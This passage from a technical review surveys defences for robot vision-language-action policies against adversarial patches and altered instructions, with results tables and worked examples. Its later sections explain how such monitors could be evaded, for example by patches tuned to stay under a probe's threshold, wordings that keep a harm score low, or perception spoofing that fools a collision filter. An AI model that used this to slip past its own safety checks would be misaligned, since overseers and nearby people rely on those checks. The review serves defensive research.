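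On a real arm, π0.5 completed nine of ten trials without an attack, four with a printed patch, and six when CertVLA defended against the patch. Only three of those six were certified. CertVLA's gain of two trials out of ten could easily be chance.

### Harm that outlasts the patch

Even a perfect remover may act too late, because cleaning the policy's current image doesn't undo actions the robot has already taken. The arm and the objects stay where the attack left them, and the robot has less time to finish.

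Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this effect in simulation with OpenVLA-OFT and EDPA patches. They let the patch act for a while, then removed it completely and let the policy continue for its remaining steps. They repeated this with a random patch of equal size for comparison. The table shows the share of episodes the robot still completed, with time measured from when the patch first clearly changed the actions.

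| Patch removed after | Long: EDPA patch | Long: random patch | Goal: EDPA patch | Goal: random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 94.8% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 0.4 seconds (one action chunk) | 70.7% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 seconds (two chunks) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 96.7% |
| 2 seconds (five chunks) | 36.2% | 95.7% | 39.3% | 93.3% |

Without any patch, the robot completed all of these episodes from the same points, so the shorter remaining time alone doesn't explain the failures. The size of the errors doesn't explain them either. When the team added random errors of the same size to the robot's actions for two seconds, the robot still completed 89.9% of the Long episodes, and 87.0% when the errors all pointed in one direction. The patch evidently pushes the robot into states that are unusually hard to leave, but the experiment doesn't show why. The original OpenVLA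 recovered even less often, completing 3.0% of episodes after the same two seconds, compared with 42.4% after a random patch.

The damage was rarely permanent. No object left the workspace, and every observed failure came from running out of steps. Some of these robots might have succeeded with more steps, or if the software had moved the arm back to a familiar position before letting the policy continue. Wu, Guo and colleagues tested neither remedy. Both would be easy to add to a remover, although moving the arm back wouldn't help if it had already knocked over the bowl.

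They did fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT to act correctly from disturbed states with the patch still in view. Success on the Long suite rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the fine-tuned version took over after 0.4 seconds, but only to 20.5% when it took over after two seconds. Ordinary training on patched images gave similar results, so the delay mattered more than the choice of training method.

These results mean that protection depends partly on how quickly a defence detects a patch. RECLAIM runs a full check at the start of a task, so it has a chance to repair a patch that is already in view. If somebody slides a patch onto the table just after a check, up to 20 control steps may pass before the next one. That is up to a second of disturbed movement at the 20 steps per second used in Wu, Guo and colleagues' experiment. BYOVLA usually checks only once, at the start, so it wouldn't detect a patch added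 later.

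## Can an attack be caught inside the model or at its actions?

An attack that gets past the filters on the prompt and the camera image still has to change the policy's internal vectors, and then the arm's movements, to do harm, so defences can look for those changes. One defence that corrects the policy's weights more than doubled a real arm's success rate when it was attacked with printed patches. But each defence covers only some attacks, and researchers have rarely tested one against an attacker who knew about it.

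Most research on defences covers the model's actions. Of the 61 defence studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 46 cover the point where a model's output becomes an action or command, 18 cover the execution of the movement, and only 10 cover the model's reasoning and internal vectors. A study can count in several categories, and many of the 46 also protect other stages. Checking actions is attractive because a dangerous movement looks the same whether the cause was a reworded request, a patch or poisoned training data. However, Liu and colleagues warn that such a check can miss false information about the scene, and that relying on it alone can lead to many unnecessary stops.

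### Suppressing the trace of a patch

*Detect and Suppress*, published by Horiba and colleagues in October 2026, looks for a patch in the policy's internal vectors. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features, each a fixed direction with a variable strength. They then switched a UADA patch on and off while the robot worked, and picked the feature whose strength changed most consistently with the patch.

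They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the policy's vectors whether a patch is in view. When the estimate passes a threshold, the defence replaces every vector h in one layer with

h − λ z d

where d is the feature's direction, z is its current strength and λ sets how much of it to remove. The main tests removed 20% to 30%. When the probe detects nothing, the vectors stay as they are.

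The table shows π0.5's success rate on LIBERO's Long suite, with 500 runs per figure. This version of π0.5 completed just over half of the tasks when it was not under attack, possibly because it used only one camera. In most tests the patch appeared in bursts of ten frames.

| What the camera image contained | No defence | Suppression after detection | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
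| UADA patch, 3 bursts | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| UADA patch, 10 bursts | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Picture of a gripper, 3 bursts | 30.4% | 46.4% | 0% |
| Picture of a gripper, 10 bursts | 4.4% | 33.6% | 0% |
| UADA patch, always in view | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Constant suppression does a lot of harm even when there is no patch. The autoencoder learned its features from runs without patches, so the chosen feature presumably also encodes something the policy uses in ordinary scenes. Removing part of it at every step would take that information away.

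The defence's gains against UADA are small, and an improvement of 2.4 points could easily be chance. With ten bursts, the real probe even did slightly better than knowing exactly when the patch was visible (29.2%). On SmolVLA, a smaller policy, the defence gained 1.0 to 1.4 points under attack and lost 4.8 points without one. It worked much better against the gripper picture, gaining 16 and 29 points.

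The last row matters most for a printed patch, which usually stays in view. While it does, the probe keeps the suppression on nearly all the time, which is as harmful as constant suppression. The method therefore seems better suited to brief interference than to a printed patch.

A probe may also miss kinds of patches it wasn't trained on. The probe trained on gripper pictures flagged only 20% of frames with a random-noise patch. The UADA probe flagged all such frames, but Horiba and colleagues did not test either probe on the attack used to train the other.

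### Suppressing harmful concepts

*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also edits internal vectors, but it looks for dangerous meanings instead of traces of a patch. It builds a dictionary of about 128 concepts, such as "bowl", "knife" and "gasoline". For each concept, a language model writes about 40 robot instructions that mention it. The team runs these through the policy and finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most. The language model also gives each concept a harm weight w between 0 and 1.

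While the robot works, SAFE-Dict approximates the policy's last internal vector as a combination of a few of these directions, with coefficients z. It then calculates

harm score = Σ wᵢ |zᵢ|

over the harmful concepts. If the score exceeds 0.85, it cuts the coefficients of the eight concepts that contribute most by 60%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "gasoline" has a weight of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.8, and "stove" has a weight of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.7. Gasoline alone contributes 0.72 and triggers nothing. Together they reach 0.93, so SAFE-Dict lowers gasoline's coefficient to 0.32 and stove's to 0.28. It leaves everything in the vector that the dictionary doesn't describe unchanged.

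In simulation, Wen and colleagues gave policies openly hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. The defence cut the share of these instructions that OpenVLA carried out from 84.7% to 7.8%, and the share that π0.5 carried out from 86.3% to 9.1%. With a written safety warning in the prompt instead, both policies still carried out more than 40%. These rates count only completed harmful actions, so a robot that dropped the can halfway would count as a success for the defence.

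The concept directions seem to correspond to particular hazards. Suppressing a single concept, such as "knife" or "bleach bottle", reduced harmful behaviour involving that object by 57 points on average, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by only 1.4 points. A dictionary works less well on tasks it wasn't built for. On a vision-language model, a dictionary built from a different benchmark lowered the rate of harmful actions from 73.4% to 27.6%, while one built from the same benchmark lowered it to 10.9%.

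SAFE-Dict can only react to hazards in its dictionary, and Wen and colleagues state that it doesn't handle perception failures. It would probably do little against a patch, or against a misspelling that sends a bowl to a plate instead of the stove, because neither bowls nor plates are dangerous. *Detect and Suppress* has the opposite gap, since a plainly worded request to burn something shouldn't trigger its probe.

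### Adding a correction to the weights

An owner can also change the policy's weights without training it. In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, showed that a correction computed on some tasks can protect a policy trained for others. They started with two OpenVLA-OFT policies, one for LIBERO's Spatial suite and one for Object. They retrained the vision encoder of each on images with EDPA patches, then subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

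Δ = retrained weights − original weights

Adding the Spatial policy's Δ to the Goal policy's vision encoder raised the Goal policy's success from 22.2% to 87.2% with patches on both cameras. The Goal policy had not been trained on patches.

Averaging the Spatial and Object corrections worked less well than using the Spatial one alone. The two corrections point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, so their average is shorter than either. In the same way, the average of one kilometre north and one kilometre east is a point only 0.71 kilometres from the start. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average Δ̄ but restore its length:

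Δ_SN = (r / ‖Δ̄‖) Δ̄

where r is the average length of the original corrections. Here this made the averaged correction 35% longer. They call the result SN-TRV, for Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector.

The table gives success rates in simulation with patches on both cameras. An attacker computed the "old" patches against the unprotected policy and the "new" ones against the policy in the same row, so the new patches are an adaptive test.

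| Change to the policy | Goal: no patch | Goal: old patches | Goal: new patches | Long: no patch | Long: old patches | Long: new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial correction | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| SN-TRV | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
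| Retraining this policy's own encoder | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

SN-TRV does almost as well as retraining the policy's own encoder. New patches still made the protected policy fail more than half of the Long tasks, but they harmed the retrained policy slightly more, so the remaining weakness seems to come from this kind of retraining and not from the transfer. A longer correction doesn't always help. When the correction was twice as long as the plain average, success under the old patches fell to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and success without patches fell too.

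The correction also shares the weaknesses of the training that produced it. On the original OpenVLA, corrections learned from EDPA patches raised success on Goal from 0% to 59.2% under EDPA, but only to 2.0% under AGSD, an attack that disrupts the policy's attention. Corrections from SARF, a different robust training method, gave success rates of 72.4% under EDPA and 71.8% under AGSD. An owner therefore needs to know which attacks the supplier trained against.

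The team then used printed patches against π0 on a real PiPER arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks under each condition. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. SN-TRV raised success with a patch to 45.8%, recovering about half of the loss. Training specifically for the attacked tasks raised it to 48.5%, but the difference from SN-TRV is small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the protected policy performed on the real arm without a patch.

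SN-TRV is a borderline case of a defence that needs no retraining. The owner needs no attack images and does no training, but somebody must first retrain related policies, for 50,000 steps each in these experiments. The protected policy runs as fast as before. The owner needs access to its weights, and its vision encoder must share an architecture and a starting point with those of the retrained policies, so a correction for OpenVLA-OFT can't protect π0. The correction changes the policy, so the owner should test it again. A supplier could presumably hide a backdoor in the correction, so its origin matters as much as the policy's.

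### Checking that images and movements agree

A defence can also compare what the cameras show with how the robot has moved. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint angles and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in each image and which way it should be moving. It compares this with the movement in the images and checks how old each frame is. If the joint sensors measure five centimetres of arm movement but the gripper is in the same place in the image, the image is probably out of date.

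ActFovea's response depends on the mismatch. If the images are late, ActFovea shifts them towards the position it has calculated. If an action chunk drifts sideways or curves unexpectedly, ActFovea may slow the movement or execute only the first few actions before replanning. If a new pattern has appeared in the image, it tries to subtract the pattern. It can run the policy on both the original and the repaired image and compare the resulting actions before choosing one. If a camera keeps sending the same frame, ActFovea ends the task and stops the arm.

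Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π0 in all four LIBERO suites, using 2,000 simulated runs per figure:

| Disturbance | No defence | Replanning more often | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Smooth drift added to action chunks | 83.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| Pattern blended into both images | 49.3% | 32.4% | 90.3% |

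More frequent replanning alone works as well against drift as the whole ActFovea system, but ActFovea also helps with the other two disturbances. In a separate test with a frozen camera image, it stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, with only two small movements after detection. Without this safeguard, the robot kept acting for another 259 steps on average.

The result for blended patterns is less relevant to adversarial patches than it looks. ActFovea recovers a hidden pixel with

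clean value = (P − αQ) / (1 − α)

where P is the value in the image, Q the pattern's value and α its opacity. If a pattern of value 200 covers a pixel of value 100 with an opacity of 0.4, the camera image contains 140, and the formula gives (140 − 80) / 0.6 = 100. A printed patch is opaque, so α is 1 and the formula divides by zero, because the image contains nothing of what lies behind the patch. ActFovea also needs a clean image from before the pattern appeared, which it wouldn't have if the patch was there from the start. The pattern in this test was an ordinary chequerboard, not one computed to mislead π0.

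More fundamentally, a successful attack can leave images and movements in complete agreement. If a misspelled instruction sends the robot to the wrong object, the gripper still appears exactly where the robot's joint angles would place it.

### Keeping the gripper away from obstacles

A control barrier filter changes an action only as much as it must to prevent a collision. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS for VLAs. Let h be the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, so that h is positive as long as they don't touch. The filter requires

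dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the gap grows, which is negative when the gripper approaches. The function α sets the fastest permitted approach. It is zero when the gap is zero, so the closer the gripper gets, the more slowly it may approach. Among all actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's action:

u_safe = arg min ‖u − u_policy‖²

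A one-dimensional example shows how this works with the settings in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The gripper moves straight towards an obstacle at 0.2u metres per second, where u is the command, and α(h) = 10h. Since the gap shrinks at 0.2u, the condition becomes −0.2u ≥ −10h, or

u ≤ 50h

Suppose that the policy keeps commanding full speed (u = 1). With 20 commands per second, each lasts 0.05 seconds:

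| Gap before the step | Highest command allowed | Command sent | Gap after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 2.0 | 1 | 3 cm |
| 3 cm | 1.5 | 1 | 2 cm |
| 2 cm | 1.0 | 1 | 1 cm |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 cm |

The filter does nothing until the gap is less than two centimetres. After that, the gap halves at every step and never reaches zero. Strictly speaking, the guarantee covers only continuous motion, so the settings matter when the filter acts only 20 times a second. With α(h) = 30h, the filter would still allow full speed at a gap of 0.9 centimetres, and the gripper would hit the obstacle within that step.

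AEGIS encloses the gripper and the obstacle in ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as h. It finds the obstacle by using a vision-language model to identify, from the instruction and a camera image, the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector then locates that object in the image, and depth measurements give its three-dimensional position and shape.

Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks and ran each method 1,600 times. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs without the filter and 68.9% with it, and its task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without the filter, the robot often knocked over obstacles, which could hide the object it had to pick up. But on the Long suite, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. Avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions that are rare in the training data, such as high above the table, and the policy may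 not recover. The tests on a real arm were video demonstrations, so these rates apply only to simulation.

The robot still hit something in almost a third of runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to obstacles that the system misidentified, located badly or modelled as too small, and to collisions involving parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect. Their mathematical guarantee depends on the ellipsoids enclosing the gripper and the obstacle. Other action filters rely on similar assumptions. ATACOM, described in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), requires the robot's state and an exact formula for each constraint.

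### Ruling out actions during decoding

Constrained decoding applies a rule while the policy is choosing its action. In *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues), the user writes the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "always stay at least half a metre from the stairs". For each candidate action, SafeDec uses an approximate model of the robot's motion to predict where the robot would go, then checks the prediction against the rule.

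The strict version removes every candidate action that would break the rule. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to entering a forbidden room, 0.3 to following the corridor and 0.1 to turning back. SafeDec deletes the first option and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25, so the robot will probably follow the corridor. A softer version only adjusts the probabilities according to how well each action satisfies the rule. In a demonstration for *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, the robot could not enter one room, so it explored others and found the apple it was looking for. Filtering during decoding lets the policy choose its own alternative, whereas a filter like AEGIS must calculate one afterwards.

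Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec on three navigation policies, not on robot arms. It could probably work with OpenVLA, which outputs its actions as tokens, although no single token determines where the gripper will go. It can't be used in its current form with π0 or π0.5, because they generate actions by flow matching instead of selecting them from a list of candidates. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) presents a related method that changes the policy's action probabilities only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of compliance with the rule.

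### Safe movements with the wrong result

A collision filter and a rule about forbidden areas can both work perfectly while the robot does what the attacker wants. Suppose the user asks the robot to put the bowl on the stove, and a small misspelling makes it put the bowl on the plate instead. The gripper carries the bowl smoothly across the table and puts it down without coming near an obstacle. The gap h stays large throughout, so the policy's action already satisfies the barrier condition and the filter passes it on unchanged. The same is true if a changed picture in the prompt makes the robot fetch a blue mug instead of a red block.

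A rule could in principle also describe the task, for example by requiring the bowl to end up on the stove. But the software would have to work out the correct destination from the same instruction that the attacker has altered. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions a barrier filter by Brunke and colleagues that enforces semantic as well as geometric safety constraints. Such constraints can forbid dangerous situations, but they would not stop a robot from delivering a harmless object to the wrong place.

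These filters also depend on perception, which may be under attack too. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example a patch makes the detector place the obstacle three centimetres too far away. When the real gap is zero, the filter calculates a gap of three centimetres and allows a command of up to 1.5, so the gripper hits the obstacle at full speed even though every step satisfies the inequality. A sign or a misleading label might also make AEGIS's vision-language model name the wrong object, which would leave the real obstacle unprotected because the model names only one. These are conjectures, since Hu and colleagues did not attack their system.

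AEGIS and the policy both use images of the same scene, so one printed pattern could affect both. Liu and colleagues recommend that every study of a monitor report whether the same attack could affect both the monitor and the policy. Separate sensors would reduce this risk. A system that used a depth sensor to avoid all solid objects, without using a model to identify them, would be harder to mislead with colours, but it would also tend to keep the gripper away from the object it has to pick up.

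### Delay, false alarms and adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues point out that even a correct intervention can be useless if it comes too late. The table compares the defences' overhead and whether anyone has tested them against an attacker who took them into account. It omits SafeDec because navigation results provide little evidence about the overhead for a robot arm.

| Defence | Added time | False alarms | Change in success without an attack | Adaptive attack |
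|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detect and Suppress* | not reported | 0.4–0.7% of frames for UADA, 9.5% for gripper pictures | π0.5 +0.2 points, SmolVLA −4.8 | not tested |
| SAFE-Dict | no slowdown in one test with a planner | not reported | −2.5 to −2.8 points | not tested |
| SN-TRV | none | none, as it has no alarm | 0 to −5.2 points | tested with new patches |
| ActFovea | not reported | not reported | +0.3 to +0.8 points | not tested |
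| AEGIS | 0.356 milliseconds per step | not reported | not measured without obstacles | not tested |

AEGIS's timing figure covers only correcting the action. Naming the obstacle with a large vision-language model presumably takes much longer, although this may need to be done only once if nothing in the scene moves. ActFovea sometimes runs the policy more than once per decision, so its delay probably varies. ActFovea can't have stopped many healthy runs, because the success rate without a disturbance didn't fall, but short unnecessary pauses wouldn't affect that rate.

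The lack of tests against attackers who know the defence is a bigger problem than the lack of timings. The probe in *Detect and Suppress* takes a fixed weighted sum of the entries of one averaged vector, so an attacker who has the weights could search for a patch that misleads the policy while keeping the sum below the threshold. An attacker could similarly search for wordings that keep SAFE-Dict's harm score low. SN-TRV has no alarm to avoid, but new patches still lowered its success on the Long suite by 33 points. An earlier check, which compared a policy's written plan with its actions, detected attacks almost perfectly until the attacker knew how it worked, and then did no better than chance. CertVLA's guarantee for small patches holds against an attacker who knows the defence, but RECLAIM, like most of the defences here, has not been tested against one.
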